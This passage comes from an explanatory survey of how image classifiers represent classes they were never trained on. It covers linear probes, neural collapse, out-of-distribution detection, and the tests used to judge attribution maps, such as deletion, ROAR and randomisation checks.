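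Sariyildiz and colleagues split the ranking into five levels of 1,000 classes and trained separate probes on each level for 31 existing networks, all from 2021 or earlier. Each class had 732 to 1,300 training pictures and 50 test pictures. The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy for five of the networks.

| Network | ImageNet's own classes | Level 1 (nearest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
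|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-50, MixUp | 77.3 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 55.6 | 53.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 57.9 |
| CLIP | 73.4 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

DINO is a self-supervised method, meaning it trains a network on unlabelled pictures. It was a point behind standard training on ImageNet's own classes, but 3.2 points ahead at level 1 and 4.5 points ahead at level 4. At level 5, it was competitive with the best networks of any size in the study. Several other self-supervised methods also beat standard training at every level, but not all did. MoCHi, for example, trailed standard training at levels 1 to 4.

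"Unseen" means something slightly different for DINO, which trained on ImageNet's pictures without their labels and so had no labels for the seen classes either. This probably explains part of why its accuracy dropped less between ImageNet and level 1 (3.7 points, compared with 7.9 for standard training). It doesn't explain why DINO was more accurate on the unseen classes.

MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels, had the opposite result. It improved accuracy on ImageNet's own classes but reduced it on every unseen level in the table. DeiT-S is a transformer, which divides a picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another. It was 3.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on familiar classes, but this lead had disappeared by level 4. A researcher who chose between these networks by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the wrong one for new classes.

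To check whether the levels simply differed in difficulty, the team also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each level, continuing to train the whole network instead of only a probe. The further a level was from ImageNet, the more the frozen features fell behind the fine-tuned network. So at least some of the decline comes from features that transfer less well.

WordNet measures distance in meaning, which may not match distance in appearance. When the team regrouped the classes using a language model's measure of similarity, the distant levels became easier. Based on this result, the team suggests that WordNet captures similarity better, but this assumes that distance causes difficulty, which the benchmark is meant to test.

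### Training objectives that pull classes apart

A training objective is the formula whose value training reduces. The usual one for classifiers, softmax cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the soft label for the correct class. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared it with eight alternatives. For each objective, they trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, then trained probes on eight other datasets, including ones covering types of food, models of car and breeds of pet.

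They also measured how tightly each network grouped the pictures of a class, using the cosine distance between two lists of activations. This is 0 if the lists have the same pattern and 1 if they are at right angles. Class separation is

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class ÷ average distance between any two pictures)

with every class given equal weight. If two pictures of the same class are 0.3 apart on average, and any two pictures are 0.5 apart, R² is 0.4. If every class shrank to a single pattern, R² would be 1.

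| Objective | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Probe on food (%) | Probe on cars (%) | Probe on pets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Penalty on large raw scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

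Cosine softmax scores a picture by the angle between its activations and each label's weights, and squared error compares the raw scores with fixed targets. Every alternative objective separated the classes more than softmax cross-entropy did. Across all nine objectives, greater class separation went with lower average probe accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

Nine objectives is a small sample, and they differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues varied the temperature of cosine softmax and kept the rest of the objective the same. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and car-probe accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is probably the study's best evidence, because neither a change of formula nor a change in ImageNet accuracy can explain the drop in probe accuracy.

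A likely reason is that an ImageNet label such as "sports car" covers many car models. An objective that gives the last layer similar inputs for all sports cars helps with that label but removes the details that distinguish one model from another. Kornblith and colleagues describe such networks as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training pictures. But when they retrained the last layer on 40,000 ImageNet pictures, keeping the classes the same, the networks with greater class separation did better.

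The pet dataset fits this account. Its best results came from networks with slightly more class separation than softmax cross-entropy produces, and 25 of its 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes, so much of this transfer test used classes the networks had already been trained on.

The damage was confined to the later layers of the network. The training objectives produced similar activations through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and fine-tuning almost removed the differences in accuracy. On cars, the network trained with softmax cross-entropy reached 91.3% after fine-tuning and the one trained with squared error reached 91.4%, although their probe accuracies had differed by 45 points. A poor probe result shows that the information is hard to read from the probed layer, but earlier layers may still contain it.

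### When a class contracts to a point

Extreme class separation leads to a state called neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, credit its discovery to Papyan and colleagues and list four properties. The activations for each class contract towards the class's average. The averages lie equally far from their common centre and as far from one another as possible. The last layer's weights for each label line up with that class's average. The network then behaves as if it assigned each picture to the nearest class average.

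With three classes, the directions from the centre to the averages would be 120° apart. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions would be −1 ÷ (K − 1), so with 1,000 classes they would be almost at right angles.

Collapse can make unseen classes easier to detect. If a network places all bears close to one point and all zebras close to another, a panda that combines features of both may land in the empty space between them. If the bears were spread out, the panda could land among them unnoticed. But collapse doesn't guarantee a gap, because the network could also place pandas exactly where it places bears.

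The same contraction makes unseen classes harder to tell apart. In the extreme case, the activations for every bear are identical and retain nothing about a particular bear's colouring or build. If a panda differs from a skunk mainly in those respects, and the network discards them for unfamiliar animals too, a probe cannot distinguish the two.

Harun and colleagues tried to get both benefits by using two parts of one network. They trained the encoder with an extra loss term that resists collapse by pushing each picture's activations away from those of its nearest neighbour. The encoder feeds into a projector, two layers whose fixed weights encourage collapse. They trained the network on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on eight other datasets. The table gives the error of probes trained on the new classes, and the share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector accepted as familiar when its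 threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Network | Part | Probe error on new classes (%) | Unfamiliar pictures accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three networks, the encoder was better for probes and the projector was better for detection. Detection was still poor, since even the best projector missed about two-thirds of the unfamiliar pictures.

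Collapse can't be the whole explanation, though. The team also trained a standard VGG17 without their changes, and its features were more collapsed than the modified encoder's, with a spread of 0.77 compared with 2.18. If collapse alone explained detection, the standard network should have been the better detector, but it accepted 94.9% of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 87.6% for the modified encoder. The same happened with ResNet-18. The standard and modified networks also differ in other ways, including how they normalise activations, and any of these could matter.

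The choice of detector may also matter. Harun and colleagues used only one, which combines all of a picture's raw scores into one number. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors across networks trained on four datasets and found that the best ones depended on how collapsed the network was. Detectors that use class averages or the boundaries between classes did better with more collapse, while those based on gradients or on the overall shape of the familiar data did better with less.

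This relationship was regular enough to use for prediction. Their method used eight measurements of a network's collapse to produce a shortlist of detectors for it, without any unfamiliar pictures for that network. They fitted the method on one network design, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. Compared with using the strongest single detector everywhere, using the shortlist's best detector reduced the gap to the best one available by 55% to 80%.

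Stronger collapse seems to favour some detectors more than others, so a result from one detector may not hold for the rest. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not treat collapse as an explanation of why networks generalise, noting that it often appears on the training pictures but not on test pictures. This matters especially for unseen classes, because the tight clusters formed in training do little to predict where the network will place a picture of a panda.

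### Two tests that disagree about label smoothing

The two ways of judging a representation can give opposite results for label smoothing. In Kotyan and colleagues' test, label smoothing improved DBM for most networks by making the soft labels within an excluded class more alike. But Kornblith and colleagues found that it made linear probes less accurate on seven of eight datasets, all except pets.

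Tighter clustering could produce both results. Harun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that label smoothing strengthens neural collapse, and they used label smoothing for that purpose in their own network. If a network groups the known classes more tightly, it may also pull most pictures of an excluded class towards the same known class, and the lost detail would make excluded classes harder to recognise with a probe. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured DBM and probe accuracy on the same networks, and lower confidence could also explain the improvement in DBM.

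Adversarial training is a second case. It improved both of Kotyan and colleagues' metrics for most of their CIFAR-10 networks, but in ImageNet-CoG an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than the standard one on the first three levels. The datasets and training details differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the probes showed no improvement like the large one in soft labels.

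The tests give different results because DBM measures how similarly a network responds to pictures of the same unseen class, while a probe measures how differently it responds to different unseen classes. A network that gives every panda and every skunk soft labels of 60% bear and 40% zebra would get a perfect DBM for both animals, even if a probe on its activations could not separate them. Another network might get a poor DBM because it gives pandas many different soft labels, even though a probe could still recognise them reliably.

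Probe accuracy is more relevant than soft labels to someone who wants to reuse a network's features, but soft labels are more relevant to someone who plans to deploy the classifier as it is, since nobody will train a probe for each unfamiliar object it is given.

### What the new labels contribute

A probe is trained on new labelled pictures, so its accuracy depends on those as well as on the network. The number of labels can change which network looks better. With one labelled picture per class at level 1 of ImageNet-CoG, the probe reached 25.9% on the standard ResNet-50 and 19.8% on DINO. With 32 pictures per class the two were almost equal, and DINO led from 64 onwards. DINO's features seem to contain more information about unseen classes, but more examples are needed to train a probe to use it.

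The number of activations may also affect the comparison. Sariyildiz and colleagues' probes had 2,048 activations for ResNet-50 but only 384 for DeiT-S, and more activations give a probe more to combine when it has plenty of labels. But they don't guarantee a better result, since VGG19, an older network, has 4,096 and still did worse than ResNet-50. The benchmark also didn't include an untrained network, which would have shown how much a probe can achieve with features that weren't learned.

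High accuracy also doesn't show that the features describe the object, since a probe can learn a spurious feature such as the bamboo behind most of the labelled pandas. It doesn't show that the original classifier uses the same information as the probe, either. In the earlier example, a probe could use the eye patches to separate pandas from skunks, but the patches had no effect on the network's own output.

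### Whether the classes were really unseen

Sariyildiz and colleagues could be fairly confident that their benchmark's classes were new to networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but some ImageNet pictures also contain unlabelled objects. They applied classifiers trained on the benchmark's unseen classes to ImageNet pictures, and classifiers trained on ImageNet's classes to the benchmark's pictures. About 2.7% of the pictures received a label with more than 99% confidence. They inspected these and found several cases where a supposedly unseen object had arguably been present in training, but thought the problem was too small to affect their findings.

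The problem is much harder to rule out for networks trained on pictures from the web. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, about 400 times as many as ImageNet's training set contains. If these included captioned photographs of a class the benchmark counts as unseen, the network had in effect received labels for that class. Sariyildiz and colleagues say they can't confirm that the classes were new to such networks, and they advise caution about those results.

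The levels measure distance from ImageNet's classes, and CLIP did not train on ImageNet, so there is no particular reason to expect its accuracy to fall from one level to the next. It rose slightly between levels 3 and 4, from 63.5% to 64.0%, although the paper states that accuracy falls at every step for all the networks. To build a comparable test for CLIP, researchers would have to search its training pictures and captions for each class, or train a new network on a collection with the test classes removed.

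## Scoring an explanation when the correct one is unknown

Unlike a probe, an attribution map explains one chosen output. The classifier has no output for the panda, so a researcher must choose another target, and that choice changes what a correct map would highlight.

### Choosing what to explain

Suppose four properties of a panda picture contribute to the network's raw scores, and to one of its internal activations, as follows.

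| Property | Bear score | Zebra score | Internal activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur texture | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Body shape | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Black-and-white colouring | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Dark patches around the eyes | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The network predicts "bear", and a faithful map for that label highlights the fur and the body shape. A faithful map for "zebra" highlights the fur and the colouring. To find out why the network prefers "bear" to "zebra", a researcher would explain the difference between the two scores. The fur would not appear in that explanation because it adds the same amount to both scores. A map for the internal activation highlights only the eye patches, which appear on neither label's map.

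A map for a soft label is different again, because softmax makes the labels compete. A small change in the raw scores changes the bear share by about

bear share × (change in bear score − average change in all scores)

where the average weights each label by its share. With shares of 60%, 39% and 1%, adding 0.1 to the bear score alone raises the bear share by 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.06), or 2.4 percentage points. Adding 0.1 to both the bear and zebra scores raises it by only 0.06 points. A soft-label map could therefore leave out the fur almost entirely, even though the raw-score map gives it as much weight as the body shape.

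All of these maps could be faithful, so comparing two methods makes sense only if both explain the same target. Even then, their maps can differ a lot. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared maps from many methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average correlation between maps was 0.48 for a ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt, a newer network. Researchers have tried several substitutes for ground truth to decide which maps to trust.

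### Removing the pixels that a map highlights

A test called *deletion* blanks out pixels in the order that a map ranks them, starting with the most important. After each step, the researcher records the soft label for the chosen class. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, write the result as the area under a curve:

Deletion = ∫₀¹ p(class | picture with a fraction θ of its pixels removed) dθ

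If a map is good, greying out its top-ranked pixels should make the soft label fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. Suppose the soft label for "bear" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the researcher greys out the top 10% of pixels, then stays at 0.1. The area is 0.05 for the first tenth of the picture and 0.09 for the rest, or 0.14 in total. If the soft label had fallen steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the whole picture, the area would have been 0.5.

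*Insertion* reverses this by starting from a black or blurred picture and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. A larger area is better. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) defines both tests for a chosen target class, so neither needs a correct label.

Both tests face the problem Sundararajan and colleagues raised. The drop to 0.1 could come from the unfamiliar grey patch instead of the lost evidence. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that the values used to fill the gaps can drastically change a model's accuracy in unintended ways.

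A useful control is to put a grey patch of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. If that patch lowers the soft label from 0.9 to 0.2, most of the original drop could have come from adding a patch, and only the remaining 0.1 from the choice of pixels. The control is imperfect, since the second patch may also cover something important.

Nieradzik and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is serious in practice. They tested 14 attribution methods and, as a check, a map of random numbers on 15 combinations of dataset and network. On average, the random map got a better deletion score than eight of the methods, including the widely used Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network.

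### Removing pixels from a picture that is already unfamiliar

A panda picture is already unfamiliar to the network before the researcher removes any pixels. Greying out part of it replaces one unfamiliar input with another, so the change in the soft label may reveal little about how the network uses the evidence.

The soft labels for a panda are also likely to be less stable. With the raw scores from the earlier example (8.0 for bear, 7.57 for zebra and 3.91 for bird), the bear share is 60%. If a grey patch raises the zebra score by 2 and leaves the bear score unchanged, the bear share falls to 17%. For a real bear with a bear score of 12 and the same other scores, the same change would lower the bear share only from 99% to 92%. Using the raw bear score as the target would avoid this problem, but a grey patch can distort raw scores as well.

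The soft label can also rise when the test removes important pixels. Greying out the panda's eye patches might make it look more like a bear. A map that correctly ranked the patches as important evidence *against* "bear" would then get a worse deletion score if the test removed them first.

Qiu and colleagues tried to correct for unfamiliar inputs by multiplying each soft label by an "inlier score", which estimates how much the altered picture resembles the training data. They also used the score to build RISE+, a version of RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the output responds. On one dataset with a ResNet-50, RISE+ was 13% worse than RISE on the ordinary deletion metric but 31% better on the corrected version, Deletion+. This reversal shows how much the choice of metric matters, but the Deletion+ result is weak evidence for RISE+ because both use the inlier score.

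Deletion+ also handles the grey-patch problem poorly. If the patch gives the picture an inlier score of 0.5, the soft label of 0.1 becomes 0.05 and the drop looks even larger. A map can therefore score better because its deletions quickly make the picture look strange. The correction works better for the opposite error, where a network stays confident about a picture that no longer contains any evidence.

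The inlier score is 1 for the original picture and 0 for a fully grey one. This assumes that the original is typical of the training distribution, but a picture from an unseen class, such as a panda, isn't. If the original resembles the known classes less than a grey rectangle does, the formula can give the same altered picture scores of both 0 and 1.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures, so its training includes grey patches. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels probably held useful information.

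An experiment on ImageNet shows why retraining matters. When 90% of the pixels in each picture were removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered pictures being unlike the ones the network was trained on, and much of the information about the label was still there.

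They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly when they removed the useless features, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

On real pictures, three common methods did no better than random rankings: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying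 Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) likewise found no drop in accuracy for integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone.

The maps may still be faithful despite these results, because ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose the original network recognises zebras by the dry grass, and a map correctly highlights the grass. After the researchers remove the grass, the new network can learn to use the stripes and remain just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that duplicated information can hide the effect of a removal, but argue that a sharp drop in accuracy is still a good sign for a map.

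*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that even a good ROAR score can mislead. In its counterexample, each image has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. A network may rely on either pixel, and a faithful map shows which one. When the map points to the second pixel, removing that pixel leaves the label easy to read from the first. A map that always points to the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets a better ROAR score because using it always removes the pixel that equals the label.

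The 2026 version of their paper tested this on real pictures by blurring attribution maps. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. It also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such problems.

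Retrained accuracy can depend on the shape of the removed area. In one experiment on a bird dataset, retrained accuracy was 71% when 50% of each picture was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28% when the same amount was removed as one random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels used the network, so a method that produces blurry, compact maps may score well simply because it removes whole regions.

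ROAR depends on the classifier's accuracy, so researchers cannot apply it directly to pandas, which the classifier has no label for. They could add a panda label, but then pandas would no longer be an unseen class.

### Changing every pixel slightly

Nieradzik and colleagues use an adversarial attack instead of removing pixels. The attack shifts each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction makes the chosen label less likely. They then undo the changes in the order that the map ranks the pixels. The map gets a good score if the soft label recovers quickly.

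The altered pictures stay very close to the originals. The soft label rose or stayed level, as expected, in 97% of steps, while 65–67% of steps went in the expected direction with deletion and insertion. Random maps correctly ranked last and edge-detector maps second to last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network.

The best method was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture, and the plain gradient came second. This may be because the test favors methods that use gradients. For such a small attack, undoing the change to one pixel should restore the output roughly in proportion to the gradient at that pixel, so the ideal order is close to a ranking by the size of the gradient.

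It also tests something narrower than deletion does. Suppose the "zebra" score stops rising once a picture contains three stripes, and the animal has 20. A tiny change to any one stripe would not affect the score, but removing all of them would lower it. An explanation method could correctly report one of these facts and fail a test for the other.

This test needs no correct label, and it makes an image of an unseen class only slightly more unfamiliar to the network. It can show how sensitive the "bear" output for a panda image is to small changes in each pixel, but not whether the network would still output "bear" if the fur were removed.

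### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and computed a new saliency map for the same picture each time. If the map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In a second check, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

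The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the weights did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several layers had changed, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately.

Passing a randomization-based sanity check is only weak evidence in favour of an explanation method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) points out that random noise scores extremely well, because two maps of independent noise have almost nothing in common. A noisy method can therefore score higher than a better one that produces clean maps.

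A faithful map can also get a poor result. Binder and colleagues note that if the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank even when the later layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that carry activations around a layer, so randomising that layer may change the output very little, and a faithful map should then change very little too.

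The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that combined two objects and trained networks to label only one of them. With this clearer task, both plain and guided backpropagation passed.

Randomisation checks need neither a correct label nor an altered picture, so they work on pandas without modification. If a panda's "bear" map barely changes after randomisation, there is reason to suspect that it mostly shows the panda's outline. If the map does change, it depends on the network in some way but could still highlight the wrong pixels.

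### Building pictures with a partly known answer

Researchers can also build a picture in which they know roughly where the evidence should be. *Unpacking “Baby”* (Santos, dos Santos and Murai, 2025) describes a test by Böhle and colleagues that arranges nine pictures in a grid, each of a different class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the picture of the target class. If a "zebra" map has 6 units of positive attribution on the zebra and 4 spread over the other pictures, it scores 0.6. An even spread over all nine pictures would score about 0.11.

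The test counts the whole zebra picture as correct, including the grass behind the animal. Its advantage over scoring the map against a box drawn around the object is that it doesn't penalise a map for showing that the network uses the background. But the test doesn't measure whether the map highlights the right part of the zebra picture. It also assumes that the other pictures contain no evidence for "zebra", which would be false if one of them showed a horse on dry grass. And the complete grid is usually unlike the images the network was trained on, even though each picture in it is similar to them.

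When the grid includes a panda, the correct answer is largely unknown, because no one can say in advance that the panda must contain the evidence for "bear". A researcher could partly work it out by first giving the network each picture separately. If the panda gets a high raw score for "bear" and the others get low ones, a "bear" map for the grid should probably highlight the panda more than the other pictures.

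Unfamiliarity may still affect the result. Santos and colleagues made grids from pictures of the same class, each containing two groups of similar pictures. The groups that received less attribution tended to have far fewer counterparts in the training data. A map might therefore give a panda little weight beside a more typical bear, even if the panda alone would produce a high "bear" score.

Synthetic scenes offer finer control. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Researchers can remove a part without leaving a grey hole in the image, measure how much the classifier's score falls, and compare that drop with the attribution the explanation gives the part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create an unfamiliar kind of image.

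Removing parts of an image gives a partial ground truth, because it shows how each removal affects the network's output but not how the network computes that output. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing only one has no effect, even though the network uses both.

Researchers could adapt the design to unseen classes by leaving one combination of parts out of training, then showing the network that new species with and without each part. The class would be unseen, but its parts and the gaps left by removing them would be familiar. This would be one of the cleaner tests available, though results on cartoon birds might not carry over to photographs of real animals.

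### Whether maps help people predict the network

Researchers can also judge a map by whether it helps people predict what the network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,150 people online to test six attribution methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, and most also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures, without maps. One group saw no maps in any round, and another saw maps that didn't depend on the network, to check whether any heat map would make people pay closer attention.

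The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the people who saw no maps, and combined the results over the three rounds. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
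| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The network that classified huskies and wolves relied on snow and grass in the background, and Grad-CAM was especially helpful for discovering this. In the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. The benefits were smaller in the leaf task, which involved two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. No method helped with two species of fox that the network often confused.

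Colin and colleagues then compared these results with deletion scores. Methods with better deletion scores were not generally more useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. This could mean that faithful maps are sometimes hard to use, but deletion measures faithfulness so poorly that its errors may explain the result instead. The comparison also covered only 18 combinations of method and task.

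They suggest that the fox maps failed because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Learning that the network uses the ears doesn't help much if both foxes have similar ears and the important difference is their exact shape. In support of this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

The design would suit unseen classes well, because participants predict the network's answer and don't need to know the correct one. They could study panda pictures that the network labels "bear" or "zebra", then predict its answers for new panda pictures. The fox result is a reason for caution, though, because the network had misclassified half of the fox pictures and would misclassify every panda picture.

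### When the scores disagree

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two methods. The table ranks four of the 14 methods by their average scores in Nieradzik and colleagues' study, where 1 is best. ReciproCAM produces coarse maps similar to those of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Small perturbations | Deletion | Insertion into a blurred picture | Insertion into a black picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
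| SmoothGrad | 1 | 5 (tied) | 12 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| ReciproCAM | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The plain gradient is near the top on two tests and last on the other two. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between datasets and networks, but the reversal is too large to ignore. Nieradzik and colleagues favour their own test partly because its rankings agree more across datasets and networks. Its average rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.43 for insertion into a blurred picture and 0.24 for deletion. Consistent rankings are useful, but a test biased towards one kind of map would also produce them.

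Binder and colleagues found a similar conflict between randomisation and removal. Guided Backpropagation did badly when they randomised the network, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when they replaced parts of the picture with blurred copies.

Newer work has not settled which tests to trust. Santos and colleagues cite a recent review that found dozens of metrics, some of them redundant or ineffective. Song and colleagues showed in 2026 that a map can rank higher without containing any more information about the network.

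Some disagreement between scores is legitimate, because tests based on tiny changes, removal and human prediction measure different things. A researcher who wants to know whether a panda's fur caused the classifier to answer "bear" should therefore choose a test that changes the fur, rather than average several scores.

| Substitute for ground truth | What it can show for a picture of an unseen class | What it leaves open |
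|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Whether the chosen output changes when highlighted pixels disappear or return | Whether lost evidence or a strange-looking picture caused the change |
| ROAR | Nothing directly, since there is no correct label | Which features the original network used |
| Small perturbations | Which pixels the chosen output is most sensitive to | What would happen if a whole feature disappeared |
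| Randomisation | Whether the map depends on what the network learned | Whether it highlights the right pixels |
| Picture grids | Whether the map favours a picture that raises the chosen score by itself | Which part of that picture matters |
| Synthetic scenes | How much each removable part affects the chosen output, if the parts are familiar | Whether the result holds for photographs |
| Human prediction | Whether maps help people anticipate the network's wrong labels | Whether an unhelpful map is unfaithful or just hard to use |

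## Attribution maps for inputs from outside the training data

A network trained on pandas has learned different things from one trained only on bears, zebras and birds, so one might expect faithful attribution maps for the same panda picture to differ between the two networks. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a similar experiment from 2020 that used clothing instead of pandas.

### The same picture in four networks

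The researchers computed attribution maps for 190 Fashion MNIST pictures with a network trained on that dataset and with three other networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet. The digit network and the bird-and-dog network were not trained on clothing. ImageNet has labels such as "sandal" and "running shoe", so many of the pictures show kinds of objects that the ImageNet network was trained on, but in a different style.

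They compared each pair of maps in two ways. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, estimates how alike two images look:

SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + c₁) × (2s₁₂ + c₂)] ÷ [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁) × (s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two images, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and s₁₂ is their covariance, which is high if the images are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Software usually applies the formula to many small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0.

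Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of pixels by attribution, regardless of how the maps look. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The table compares the clothing network's maps with those of the other three networks for eight of the 15 methods. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of a picture. LIME hides parts of the picture and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Pattern Attribution estimates which part of each signal is noise, then passes the output score back through the network.

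| Method | SSIM: digits | SSIM: birds and dogs | SSIM: ImageNet | Rank: digits | Rank: birds and dogs | Rank: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
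| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Pattern Attribution | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

The researchers concluded that the maps look alike but rank the pixels differently, and they advised caution about judging a network by looking at its maps. They said the visual similarity was especially strong for the ImageNet network, but SSIM was lower for that network than for the digit network with 12 of the 15 methods.

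The lack of rank correlation also had exceptions. Guided Backpropagation reached 0.51 with the digit network, and squaring SmoothGrad raised its correlation from about 0 to 0.37. Squaring discards the signs of the attributions but keeps the order of their sizes. The clothing and digit networks therefore tended to give large attributions to the same pixels, but often with opposite signs, so that a pixel counted for the output in one network and against it in the other. This means that a rank correlation near zero can occur even when two networks give large attributions to the same pixels.

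### Why unrelated networks can give similar maps

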